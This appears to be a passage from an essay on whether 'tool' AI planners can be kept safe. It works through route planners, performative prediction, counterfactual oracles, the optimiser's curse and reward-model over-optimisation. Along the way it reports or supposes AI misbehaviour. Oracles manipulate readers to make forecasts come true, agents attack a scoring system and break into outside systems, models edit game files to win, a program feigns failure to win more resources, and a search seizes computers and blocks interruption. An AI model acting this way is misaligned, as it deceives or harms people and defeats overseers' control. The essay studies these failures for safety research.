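Another option is to build a specialised system for each problem. One of Ngo's critics conceded that a program might cure cancer this way if it worked in an environment simple enough for people to specify exactly what they wanted. For instance, it might output only molecules. That would rule out blackmail and bank transfers, but some molecules are poisons, so its outputs would not be as harmless as chess moves. Drexler's translation service has a similar problem. Its task is bounded, but text can contain nearly anything, so its safety has to come from how developers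 train and test it.

Nobody can write out the whole plan for a long project in advance. Even in chess, a complete plan would need a reply to every possible move by the opponent, and it would be too big to store. Research is even harder to plan, since a surprising experiment can change which questions are worth asking. A commenter argued that an oracle can therefore do only four things with such a project. It can report that it found no plan, or that it ran out of time or memory. It can recommend running another reasoning system that responds to events as they happen, in which case people have to make that system safe instead. Or it can ask for constant updates and output one small step at a time, and people usually won't be able to tell what the step is for.

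A chess engine already works in the last of these ways, and it is safe because each step is a chess move, but one small step from a general planner could be an email. The commenter did not think every useful task would run into this problem, and said that an enormous amount of fast trial and error might be enough to cure cancer.

Developers could also limit a planner to teaching, so that people do the work themselves. Participants in the same discussion debated whether a perfect chess book could help a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. One was very confident that Carlsen would win easily even if God had written the book, because the beginner would still calculate slowly and overlook captures. Another replied that the best possible book might teach a hundred new concepts, each as useful as the ones strong players now rely on, and so make up for much of the calculation.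 The sceptic conceded after hearing about research on "machine teaching", in which carefully chosen examples had dramatic effects on learning. If the optimist was right, a planner that wrote only textbooks could be very useful, perhaps even for research on AI safety. But its readers would have to learn the subject before they could use its help.

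## A fixed world model that leaves out the user

A commenter on LessWrong summarized the safety case: "Google Maps does not manipulate you, because it does not see you." A route planner predicts nothing about its users, whereas a planner that wrote good chess textbooks would have to predict which mistakes its readers tend to make.

Such a model can be called "fixed" in three senses. Its concepts are fixed because programmers decided in advance to represent the world as junctions, links and times. Its data are fixed because the search uses the travel times it receives and cannot send out a car to check a road. It also leaves out the user, since it contains neither the user's reactions nor the planner's own output. A planner can have one of these properties without the others. A program that forecasts an election from last week's polls has fixed data, but its programmers could still add a term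 for how voters respond to published forecasts.

### Concepts that people supply

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, objects that Google Maps is not a relevant example, because it operates strictly within a model that people gave it. A generally intelligent system, in her sense, starts with few assumptions about the world, perhaps no more than a person does, and constructs a sophisticated model for itself. She counts a system as constructing models if it can adapt to many different environments, even if no part of its code looks like a model. She suspects that even an AI that only solved mathematical problems would have to form its own models of how mathematics behaves. (She also doubts that it matters much whether a person or the AI carries out the plan.)

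Kosoy concludes that such a system will find the usual intermediate goals worthwhile, because any sufficiently sophisticated model implies that they are useful. This follows for a planner that ranks outcomes in the world, as Karnofsky's does, but not for a system whose objective ranks only translations or proofs, however much it knows about money and influence.

Her premise about learned models has held up well. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which Assran and colleagues described in 2025, plans with a model learned from data. They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. The network turns video into a long list of numbers, and it learned by predicting the numbers for hidden parts of a video. The researchers then used less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings to train a second network, which predicts how moving the arm would change the numbers.

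To set a task, the researchers supply a photograph of the result they want, such as a cup in a new place. The program tries out many sequences of movements inside the model and looks for the one with the lowest

cost(*a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*k*</sub>) = |*z*(*a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*k*</sub>) − *z*<sub>goal</sub>|,

where *z*(*a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*k*</sub>) is the list of numbers that the model predicts after those movements, *z*<sub>goal</sub> is the list for the photograph, and the bars stand for the total difference between the two. The robot makes the first movement, a camera takes a new picture, and the program plans again. The system could pick up and move objects in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data.

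The cost plays the same role as driving time in A*, but no programmer chose to put cups in the model. The user still plays no part in the planning, since the plans are arm movements and the cost compares two pictures. However, this is harder to check than in a road graph, where a programmer can confirm that there is no entry for the driver. Nobody can look through V-JEPA 2's lists of numbers that way, and the million hours of internet video it was trained on must include many people reacting to what they see and hear.

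Fixed concepts are easy to check, but they leave out things that matter. Communications of the ACM's *You Can Get There From Here* reports that during wildfires in the Los Angeles area in 2017, some navigation apps routed drivers into danger because the roads there were empty. The apps' data were correct, but their models accounted only for traffic and not for fire, so they treated evacuated roads as fast routes.

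### Data that people supply

Karnofsky proposed holding his general planner's data fixed, but not its concepts. Some people had told him that even a tool would need to gather information to score its options, and that this is something agents do and could be dangerous. Karnofsky answered that a tool takes its existing data as given. It might have a short list of safe ways to get more, such as querying Google. If other data would help, the tool would print a suggestion of what to collect and why, and a person would decide.

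In the mayor's case, the program might rank the rush-hour charge first, with a note that two weeks of traffic counts on the ring road could put the buses ahead. The mayor would then decide whether to order the counts. Karnofsky expected people to relax the rule gradually, one domain at a time. If the mayor had approved a hundred requests for traffic counts and none had caused trouble, her programmers might let the program order counts without her approval.

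This is a good answer to the charge that a tool must secretly be an agent, but it is less convincing as a forecast of what people will build. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that a planner able to answer any question from data it already had would need an enormous amount of data. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that some data are far more informative than others, so a program that chooses what to look at next can learn more from less. In experiments that compare several treatments, for example, moving subjects to the treatments that are proving hardest to measure can improve precision by 50 percent or more over equal groups. A developer who makes the program wait for permission gives up some of that advantage.

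Language models that search the web already collect their own data, and most searches fit Karnofsky's idea of a simple, safe action. Problems arise when the list of permitted actions is long. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they were partly collecting data on the system that scored their tests.

Even perfectly fixed data would not keep the reader out of the model. The data set that Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed was so large that it would surely record how mayors respond to reports, and a good prediction function would use that information and often need it. For example, a rush-hour charge shortens commutes only if the mayor keeps it in place through the first month of public anger, so a program that predicts the charge's effect after five years has to predict whether she will do so.

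### Drivers who follow the advice

Even Google Maps no longer leaves out its users entirely. Its traffic data come from roads where many people are following its directions. The model does not represent the driver, but how drivers respond to its directions affects later travel times.

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that drivers who each choose a sensible route can all end up worse off. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End every morning, through either A or B. The link from Start to A is narrow and takes *T*/100 minutes when *T* drivers use it, and the link from A to End always takes 45 minutes. On the other route, the link from Start to B always takes 45 minutes and the link from B to End takes *T*/100. The drivers split evenly, and everyone's trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. The town then opens a shortcut from A to B that takes no time to travel.

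| Stage | Start–A–End | Start–B–End | Start–A–B–End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortcut opens | 2,000 drivers, 65 minutes | 2,000 drivers, 65 minutes | closed |
| One driver tries it | 1,999 drivers, 65 minutes | 2,000 drivers, 65 minutes | 1 driver, 40 minutes |
| More drivers switch | no drivers (would take 70 minutes) | 1,500 drivers, 85 minutes | 2,500 drivers, 65 minutes |
| Everyone has switched | no drivers (would take 85 minutes) | no drivers (would take 85 minutes) | 4,000 drivers, 80 minutes |

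Everyone's drive now takes 15 minutes longer than it did before the town built the shortcut. No driver can save time by going back alone, because either of the old routes would take 85 minutes. All 4,000 drivers would save time if they agreed to ignore the shortcut.

A route planner given the travel times from the second row would recommend the shortcut and predict a trip of 40 minutes. That prediction is correct for one driver, but if the planner shows it to all 4,000, it is wrong by a factor of two. The search works correctly, but the model doesn't account for other people reading the same advice.

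The paradox does not depend on apps, since drivers who found the shortcut by themselves would end up in the same jam. When travel times rise linearly with traffic, as they do here, a new road can't increase total travel time by more than a third. The paradox seems to happen on real roads too. Traffic around central Seoul sped up after the city tore down an expressway. Branwen uses the paradox to argue that no firm boundary separates an algorithm from its surroundings. A navigation app is meant for many drivers to act on its output, and he describes them as becoming its appendages.

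In Newtown, Connecticut, between 125 and 150 vehicles use a narrow road called Hall Lane on a normal day. The town's police chief told Communications of the ACM that whenever something blocked the nearby interstate, navigation apps sent 600 drivers down the lane, some of them in coaches or in lorries with 50-foot trailers. At least three heavy vehicles got stuck. Newtown eventually made the lane one-way. Berkeley, California, instead put giant flowerpots in its intersections to slow cars down. Once the lower speeds entered the apps' data, the apps stopped recommending those streets.

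### Measuring what navigation apps do to traffic

Cases like Hall Lane show that apps can move a jam to a worse place, but not whether they make traffic worse overall. The introduction to *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) describes theoretical work that assumes each app user minimises their own travel time, and links widespread app use to less efficient traffic. The effect is harder to study in real cities, because researchers can't repeat the same rush hour with and without the apps.

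In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome, using GPS records from private cars. They gave some drivers routes from real services, including Google Maps, and let the others choose a route close to the fastest, with some random error. They raised the share of app users from zero to 100 percent, ten points at a time, and repeated each step ten times with different drivers in each group.

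When every driver used an app, the number of road segments that any car drove on fell by 12 to 14 percent in Florence, 10 to 14 percent in Rome and 4 to 7 percent in Milan, depending on the service. In heavy traffic, a moderate number of app users lowered carbon dioxide emissions in all three cities. In Milan, emissions kept falling as more drivers adopted Google Maps or the TomTom services, with cuts of 19 to 22 percent at full adoption. But in Rome, the benefit of Google Maps peaked when 40 percent of drivers used it, and high adoption raised emissions to about 2 percent above the level with no app. For Bing Maps, the increase was 9 percent. The apps in Rome sent cars onto main roads that were already busy, which may explain why the results there differed from Milan's. A TomTom service that tries to save fuel on each trip followed much the same pattern as the other services.

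The simulation probably overstates the problem. Cornacchia and colleagues asked the services for routes on future dates, so the routes reflected typical traffic, not the jams that the advice was causing. A live app would detect some of those jams and send later drivers elsewhere.

Google has since tested the effect on real drivers. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes an experiment on about 100 regularly congested road segments in each of ten large American cities. Over six months, the researchers switched from day to day between the normal algorithm and a version that penalised those segments, so that drivers with an alternative of similar length would take it. The change affected fewer than 2 percent of trips. Speeds rose by around 2 percent on the chosen segments and by about 0.35 percent across all the affected roads, including those that received the extra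 cars. These results show that the normal algorithm, which optimises each trip separately, leaves room for improvement. They don't show whether cities would be better off without apps, because the experiment only compared routing rules. Arora and Kreidieh note that no leading navigation product yet optimises routes for the whole system.

In this experiment, people chose advice based on how they expected drivers to respond. The planner still added up link costs, some of which engineers had raised, much as the shop owner in the earlier example paid to lower one. If Google instead trained a program to set the link costs and rewarded it whenever traffic across the city improved, that program would be steering drivers through the directions they read. It could do little harm, because it would be choosing among routes of similar length, but part of the system would now rank advice by its effect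 on the people who followed it.

### Forecasts that alter what they forecast

Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt named and formalized the general phenomenon in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if making it changes the outcome it is about. Let *r* be the forecast and *D*(*r*) the distribution of outcomes once people have reacted to *r*. Ordinary machine learning assumes a distribution *D* that is the same whatever the forecast.

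When a model's forecast is wrong, developers usually collect new data and retrain the model. For example, an app forecasts the time it takes to cross a bridge, and longer forecasts scare some drivers away, so that a forecast of *x* minutes leads to an actual crossing time of 45 − *x*/2. If the app first forecasts 20 minutes, crossing takes 35. If it then forecasts 35, crossing takes 27.5, and after that 31.25. The forecasts converge to 30 minutes, which is correct even though everyone reads it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under certain conditions, mainly that people don't react too strongly to the forecasts. If drivers did react too strongly, each new forecast would be further off than the last.

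A forecast is called *stable* if it is the best forecast of the outcomes it produces. A situation can have several stable forecasts, and some may be much worse for people than others. Suppose the mayor's town depends on a bus company that is short of money, and a respected program publishes a forecast of the company's future.

| What the town reads | Chance that the company survives |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% |
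| "The company will survive" | 90% |
| "The company will go bankrupt" | 2% |

The gloomy forecast comes true because lenders call in their loans and passengers buy cars. Both forecasts are stable, since publishing either one makes it likely to come true. A program that starts with the cheerful forecast and checks it against events would keep it. But a program that picks the forecast most likely to be right after publication will predict bankruptcy, which is right 98 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the cheerful forecast. That prediction ruins the bus company, even though the program was selecting only for accuracy.

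### When the objective runs through the reader

Viliam_Bur told his story of the patient and the fatal prognosis as an objection to Karnofsky's separation of planning from acting. In the thread *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, he replied that speaking to someone is also an action, so even a tool acts when it reports. If the program can predict how people respond to its words, its search for the easiest solution also becomes a search for the easiest way to report it, with the two chosen in combination. In Viliam_Bur's original version, the program also predicts that the patient will die in terrible pain. The patient panics and takes his own life clumsily and painfully, so the report turns out to be accurate in every detail.

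Another commenter objected that the report was wrong by the program's own standard, because it ruled out the disease going away and then counted its disappearance as a success. Bur answered that the program was searching for a reply that was technically correct and cheap, which its builders might have thought was a reasonable request. The death did not affect the score.

A commenter in the same thread raised a better objection, which was that a tool would choose its answer and its wording separately, as in Karnofsky's proposal. The commenter expected that programmers would have to deliberately build in the behaviour Bur described.

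The difference between the two designs is small when written down. Let *s*(*r*, *y*) be the score for giving report *r* when the outcome is *y*. A planner that leaves out the reader chooses the report with the highest

E<sub>*y*∼*D*</sub>[*s*(*r*, *y*)],

the average score over outcomes that do not depend on the report. It can improve its score only by describing the world better. A planner that takes its reader into account, and that its designers score by what happens afterwards, chooses the report with the highest

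E<sub>*y*∼*D*(*r*)</sub>[*s*(*r*, *y*)].

It can also improve its score by changing the world to match the report. A program therefore has an incentive to manipulate the reader only if its objective rewards the effects of the reader's response. Knowing about the reader is not enough to create that incentive, since a program could predict exactly how the mayor would take bad news and still print the news unchanged, as long as the printout wasn't scored on her response.

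Dangerous objectives can sound harmless in English. *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* considers a program that chooses its explanations to bring the user's beliefs closer to reality. If the program can predict what users will do, it can also meet this objective by choosing explanations that lead them to bring reality closer to their beliefs. A program that aimed at the user's happiness would have a reason to persuade the user to take drugs.

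Developers can also create such an objective without meaning to. When they train a language model on users' ratings of its answers, the reward depends on the reader's response, and training will favour whatever earns high ratings, including flattery. The commenter who expected manipulation to require deliberate programming came to doubt it later in the thread, after someone pointed out that a general predictor has plenty of data about its own past behaviour and could treat that behaviour like any other fact about the world. The commenter then suspected that a predictor that began to make its forecasts come true would learn that this worked and keep doing it.

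In 2011, Tallinn listed "manipulative answers" among the side effects that Karnofsky needed to rule out. Karnofsky's pseudocode rules out an explicit incentive to give them, but it doesn't show how the prediction function became so good. If its makers improved it by publishing forecasts and rewarding the ones that came true, they may have selected for manipulative answers anyway.

### Effects that a model leaves out

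Leaving the user out of a planner's world model removes a reason to manipulate them, but the planner's output still has effects, and it cannot avoid harmful effects that it cannot represent. The apps that sent coaches down Hall Lane had no incentive to harm anyone, but they also had no way to take the harm into account.

Anthropic investigated a much more serious version in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In four incidents, Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions told them that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence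 that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

Those models were agents, so the incidents are weak evidence of how a tool would behave, but they are relevant to any plan to make a planner safe by having it assume its output changes nothing. If that assumption is false, the planner still has no reason to restrain its output, and a capable planner may also find evidence against the assumption. The Claude models had such evidence and gave it too little weight. A planner that weighed it correctly would drop the assumption its designers relied on.

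### Counterfactual oracles

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher then at Oxford, proposed a way to leave out the reader without deceiving the planner about anything. He and Xavier O'Rorke describe it in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). The oracle writes its report, and a random device then decides whether anyone will read it. Occasionally, say one time in a hundred, the device erases the report unread. People wait to see what happens and score the erased report against it. The other 99 times they read the report, and the oracle gets no score. If *E* equals 1 when the device erases the report and 0 otherwise, the oracle maximises the average of

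*E* · *s*(*r*, *y*).

The oracle can be rewarded for a report only when nobody has read it, so its best strategy is to describe what would happen without the report. Even if it knew everything about its readers, it would gain nothing by manipulating them, because an unread report can't influence anyone. Asked about the bus company, it would give an 85 percent chance of survival.

The main drawback is that the forecast ignores the effect of people reading it. Sometimes this does not matter. If the oracle predicts an epidemic and the town prevents it by acting on the warning, the forecast was wrong but extremely useful. In Braess's example, however, the oracle would predict that the shortcut takes 40 minutes, which is true as long as nobody receives the advice, and 4,000 drivers would follow it and spend 80 minutes on the trip. A commenter suggested a partial remedy for a similar design, in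 which the oracle predicts what will happen if it returns a blank page. The oracle could also predict what would happen if people read its answer, and attach a warning whenever the two predictions differed by much.

A participant in the thread where Bur made his argument pointed out that users who lose a report will probably ask the oracle the same question again. They will act on the second answer, and their actions will affect the score of the first. Another participant worried that many copies of an oracle could coordinate, each giving answers that made the others' predictions more accurate. People could reduce both risks by not repeating an erased question until the outcome is known, but this would be hard to enforce for a service with millions of users. It would also leave users without an answer until then, which would be a five-year wait for a forecast about the next five years.

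The scoring rule also addresses only one kind of danger. If people ask for the design of the best possible oracle, the correct answer might be a machine that collects its own data and pursues accuracy by any means. A counterfactual oracle would have no incentive to get that machine built, but the design would be just as dangerous.

Steven Byrnes suggested going further, with a system that has no concept of itself as something that produces output. Users would have it search its world model for the least improbable scenario in which someone finds a cure for cancer within ten years, rather than ask it for a plan. The scenario might involve a scientist who combines two existing therapies, which people could then try. But in a world with capable AI, the least improbable scenario might be one in which researchers ask an AI and follow its instructions. The system would have to predict those instructions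 to fill in the details, so its report would be a prediction of another planner's output, shaped by whatever aims that planner had.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a more ambitious design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They call it Scientist AI, because it is meant to explain the world without acting in it. One part of the system generates theories that could account for the data, and another part answers questions by weighing the theories. If *M* stands for a theory, the probability that the system should give for *y* is

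P(*y* | *D*) = Σ<sub>*M*</sub> P(*y* | *M*) · P(*M* | *D*),

where *D* is now the data. Each theory's prediction counts in proportion to how plausible the data make the theory. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. Apart from scientific research, he hopes to use the system as a guardrail that estimates how likely an AI agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

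Unlike a road graph, this system's model would be learned and would include people. The safety is supposed to come from the objective. The data and starting assumptions determine the formula's one correct value, and developers train the system to match it. A report would not get any closer to that value by changing the world.

The argument has a gap in the cases where readers react to the answer. If the town will read the answer, the bus company's chance of survival depends on what the answer is. Both 90 percent and 2 percent would then be consistent with the data, and the formula does not determine which to report. The designers would have to add a rule, for instance that every question refers to a world in which nobody reads the answer, and their design would then have the same drawbacks as Armstrong's. Computing the formula exactly is also impossible, because there are far too many theories.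 A neural network has to approximate it, and people would have to check that the network had learned to approximate the formula and not something that only agreed with it during training.

Even a perfect Scientist AI would contain a great deal of information about its readers, and it would answer questions equally well whether the purpose was honest or dishonest. If the mayor asked which wording of her proposal was most likely to get it through the council, the system would answer. As in Tallinn's main loop, a short program could keep asking which message would persuade the councillors, and then send it. That program would manipulate them as well as any agent could, although the system making the predictions would have no incentive to.

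## Weak search

Weak search is the feature that fits Google Maps least. Dijkstra's algorithm, A* and contraction hierarchies all search more thoroughly than any human adviser answering a question. They are exact, so they find the best route even among the more than 137 billion in the 20-by-20 street grid.

The search is weak only because it is limited to the graph. For example, a route planner can find the fastest way to drive to a meeting, but it cannot find the option of holding the meeting by phone.

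Using a more powerful search within the road graph makes no difference to safety, because once a search always finds the best route, a stronger one can't improve on it. For example, contraction hierarchies compute routes much faster than Dijkstra's algorithm, but the routes take just as long to drive.

### Problems without an exact search

When programmers trade exactness for speed, the answer starts to depend on how the program searches. Suppose the planner for the drive to the Station used weighted A* with *w* = 3. It would rate Home–B at 2 + 3 × 5 = 17 and Home–A at 4 + 3 × 4 = 16. Because A is estimated to be closer to the Station, the planner would extend Home–A, reach the Station after 9 minutes and stop. The exact search found an 8-minute route through B on the same map with the same objective.

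Yudkowsky expected general planners to be in this situation nearly all the time, and cited the Rubik's Cube as evidence. *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* adds that people still could not compute the shortest solution for every position. That needs correcting, because in 1997 the computer scientist Richard Korf published a program that finds a shortest solution to any given position if it runs for long enough. It searches much like A* and takes its optimistic estimates from tables. One table lists the fewest turns needed to put the eight corner pieces right, ignoring the rest. Solving the whole cube takes at least that many turns.

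Korf's program still supports Yudkowsky's view that better solutions require new methods, because a person had to think of the tables. People also invented contraction hierarchies. A planner that had to invent such methods itself would have to search programs as well as turns of a cube, and a program can do nearly anything. Asking for a stronger search can therefore widen the plan space.

### Bostrom on powerful search

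In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers software that searches for whatever meets a given criterion for success, without a programmer having worked out the steps. He warns that a powerful search may meet the criterion in a way its designers never imagined.

One of his examples involves an evolutionary algorithm, a program that makes random changes to a design and keeps the versions that score best. Researchers used it to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. They left out the capacitor, a part that had seemed indispensable. The algorithm still found a working circuit, which used the circuit board's tracks as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers.

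This algorithm was nowhere near superintelligent, so even a weak search can surprise people. It could find the radio because the researchers tested its designs on a physical board, which meant the plan space included everything the board could do in that room. A simulator that modelled only the intended components would have ruled the radio out.

Bostrom also thinks the search itself may begin to behave like an agent. A sophisticated program has to decide where to look first, what data to collect and how to use its computers. If it ranks search methods by how likely they are to produce an answer, the top-ranked method might begin by acquiring more computers and stopping people from interrupting the search. Tallinn had the same worry when he suggested asking an oracle a really hard question, and Bostrom explains how the problem could arise. A* also selects what to examine next, but only from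 its list of partial routes.

A participant in the online discussion of Bostrom's book replied that some searches are too transparent for this to happen. The participant gave the example of a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. A programmer can pause it, examine its state and predict exactly what it will do next, even without knowing the final answer. The participant thought that only opaque searches, such as ones that use neural networks, could produce an agent internally.

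That is a good reply to the worry that the search will become an agent, at least for solvers of that kind, but it doesn't address unforeseen solutions. The evolutionary algorithm only changed, tested and kept designs, and anyone could have predicted its next step, but nobody predicted the radio. The reply also doesn't cover today's general planners, which are neural networks. As another participant noted, training is itself a search, and the network it finds may be an agent whose goals differ from the ones the training rewarded.

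Another suggestion in the same discussion was to keep the search weak by giving the program a fixed amount of energy to find a solution and requiring it to halt when that ran out. Someone objected that a program with its own aims could pretend to fail at hard questions until its users raised the limit. In response, the proposer suggested making the program hand over randomly chosen parts of a record of its calculations, so that a faked failure would be hard to hide. It remained unclear whether people could spot deception in the record of a very complex task.

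### The optimiser's curse

A search can also go wrong just by comparing scores. If the scores contain errors, the highest-scoring plan is likely to be one the planner has overrated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and showed how it affects decisions based on estimated values.

Suppose *n* plans all have the same true value *v*, and the planner gives plan *i* the score

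*s*<sub>*i*</sub> = *v* + *ε*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where the errors *ε*<sub>*i*</sub> are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. Each score is right on average. But the planner picks the highest, and on average that score is too high by

*σ* · *n* ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> *φ*(*x*) d*x*,

where *φ* is the standard bell curve, Φ(*x*) is the area under it to the left of *x*, and the integral runs over all values of *x*. The formula is a special case of one in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). For three plans it gives 0.85 standard deviations, and for 30 about 2, the same figures as in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post on the subject.

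In practice, plans differ in quality, so picking the top score also favors better plans. The last column below assumes that true values and errors follow bell curves of equal width. Half of the winner's lead over the average plan is then real, and half is error.

| Plans compared | Overrating of the winner if all plans are equally good | True quality of the winner, above average, if plans differ as much as the errors do |
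|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 |

All figures are in standard deviations. They grow slowly with the number of plans searched, so searching a million plans inflates the winner's estimated value only about three times as much as searching ten. With errors like these, people who search more plans end up with better ones, though they are also more disappointed. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) confirms that the expected disappointment is smaller when the true values of the options are further apart.

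For a driver, the curse is a small nuisance. If ten routes all take 30 minutes and the planner's predictions have a standard deviation of 2 minutes, it will display a time of about 27 minutes, and the driver will arrive 3 minutes late. (Real routes share roads, so their errors are not independent and the effect is smaller.) The driver can lose more when some routes really are slower, but there is a limit. If every predicted time is within *e* minutes of the truth, then

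true time of the chosen route ≤ its predicted time + *e* ≤ predicted time of the best route + *e* ≤ true time of the best route + 2*e*.

If travel-time estimates are off by at most 5 minutes, the driver loses at most 10 minutes compared with the fastest route. This limit does not depend on the number of routes, so a stronger search cannot raise it. However, the limit covers only what the objective measures, and a planner with no information about wildfires can still choose a burning road.

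The usual remedy for the curse is to combine each score with a prior estimate of how good such plans tend to be, which pulls uncertain scores towards the average. If all scores are equally uncertain, this corrects the prediction but doesn't change the ranking. It can change which plan is chosen when some plans are much harder to score than others.

A commenter on the LessWrong post gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled as holding 50. The other nine each hold 45, but their labels can be wrong by up to 19 in either direction, and the highest is 60. Anyone who takes the box labeled 60 gets five fewer coins than the accurately labeled box holds.

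The mayor's planner has the same problem if it compares thousands of untried schemes with a bus timetable that other towns have used. Its estimates are least accurate for the untried schemes, so one of them will probably come top.

### Errors with heavy tails

The table assumes normally distributed errors, which are very rarely enormous. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as with city sizes and insurance losses. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the result is very different when errors are heavy-tailed. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

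Let the score be *V* + *X*, where *V* is a plan's true value and *X* is an independent error. Suppose a planner accepts only plans that score above a threshold *t*. As *t* rises, the average true value of the accepted plans goes one of two ways:

- if the tail of *X* is light enough and *V* has no upper limit, it rises without limit
- if the tail of *X* is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than that of *V*, it falls back to the average of all plans.

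When errors are heavy-tailed, nearly every plan with a very high score got it through a very large error. For example, suppose the true values still follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, but the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*<sup>2</sup> for *x* above 1. Among a million plans, the largest error will typically be around 1,000, which is far larger than any difference in quality. The highest-scoring plan will be better than a randomly chosen one by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation, compared with 3.4 standard deviations when the errors were normal.

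This is not necessarily catastrophic, since a plan of average quality might be harmless. The danger is greater when high scores and harm have the same cause. If the mayor's objective counts only minutes of commuting, shutting the factories scores very well because workers lose the jobs they commuted to, which is also why it would be a disaster.

There is some reason to expect errors to have heavier tails for open-ended plans than for routes. Errors in a route's predicted time mostly add up link by link, and sums of many small errors tend towards a bell curve. The effects of a long plan can depend on one another, so each misjudgement multiplies the next, and products of many random factors tend to have heavy tails. Nobody has measured this for general planners.

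Kwa and colleagues tested *reward models*, networks trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Developers use these predictions as scores when they train a language model. The researchers had two reward models rate 30,000 strings of random text, and one of them also rate 16,000 texts by the language model Llama 7B-chat. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. One result on random text was ambiguous, but overall the scores looked light-tailed. The researchers warn that other sources of reward may be heavy-tailed.

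They also show that a common safeguard, penalising a model for moving away from its original behaviour, fails when tails are heavy. A model can raise its average score by any amount, with almost no penalty, if it behaves normally almost all the time and very occasionally produces an answer with an extremely high score.

### Over-optimised language models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a search optimizes too hard for an imperfect score. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so the OpenAI researchers used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it using up to 90,000 comparisons. They then searched for answers that the smaller models scored highly and checked how the gold model scored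 them.

The simplest search was best-of-*n*, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. To measure how far this moves the output from the model's usual behaviour, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For best-of-*n*, it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* as its square root, the gold score followed

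*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The gold score rises at first, peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and then falls, even as the search keeps finding answers that the small model prefers. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original behaviour had much the same effect as stopping the training early.

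The fall matters because independent normal errors can slow the improvement but not reverse it, as the table of plans shows. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. The error then depends on what the search is doing, so light tails alone do not make a reward model safe to optimise. Gao and colleagues did not expect that their models could deliberately manipulate the score, and they warned that the formulas might not hold for models that could.

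Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how hard it is worth searching with a given amount of human feedback. In their idealised model, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons that trained the reward model and *K* is the limit on the KL divergence. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, more searching gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. For best-of-*n*, *K* is about log *n* − 1, so the number of answers worth searching grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

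More feedback raises the limit slowly. When feedback is the bottleneck, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons, and 8,192 answers to each of 128 test questions. Without noise in the comparisons, the predicted curve explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the peak gain. For the smallest reward model, though, a plain logarithm fitted about as well. Both experiments used a machine's preferences in place of people's, so they leave out any gap between what people choose and what they want.

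### Search strength and plan space together

How dangerous a strong search is depends on what it searches.

| | Closed plan space | Open plan space |
|---|---|---|
| Weak search | A driver compares three routes on a paper map | Someone asks a language model for one plan and uses the first answer |
| Strong search | Google Maps finds the best route across Europe | Language models edit a game's files to beat a chess engine |

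Google Maps combines a strong search with a closed plan space, so its safety must come from the plan space. A closed plan space also has to be free of terrible plans, and the one used by the program that could empty a tank into the river was not. A weaker search would only make Google Maps produce slower routes. Weak search matters for safety only when the plan space is open, where it makes a planner less likely to find a plan that scores well for disastrous reasons, but also less likely to find an unusually good one.

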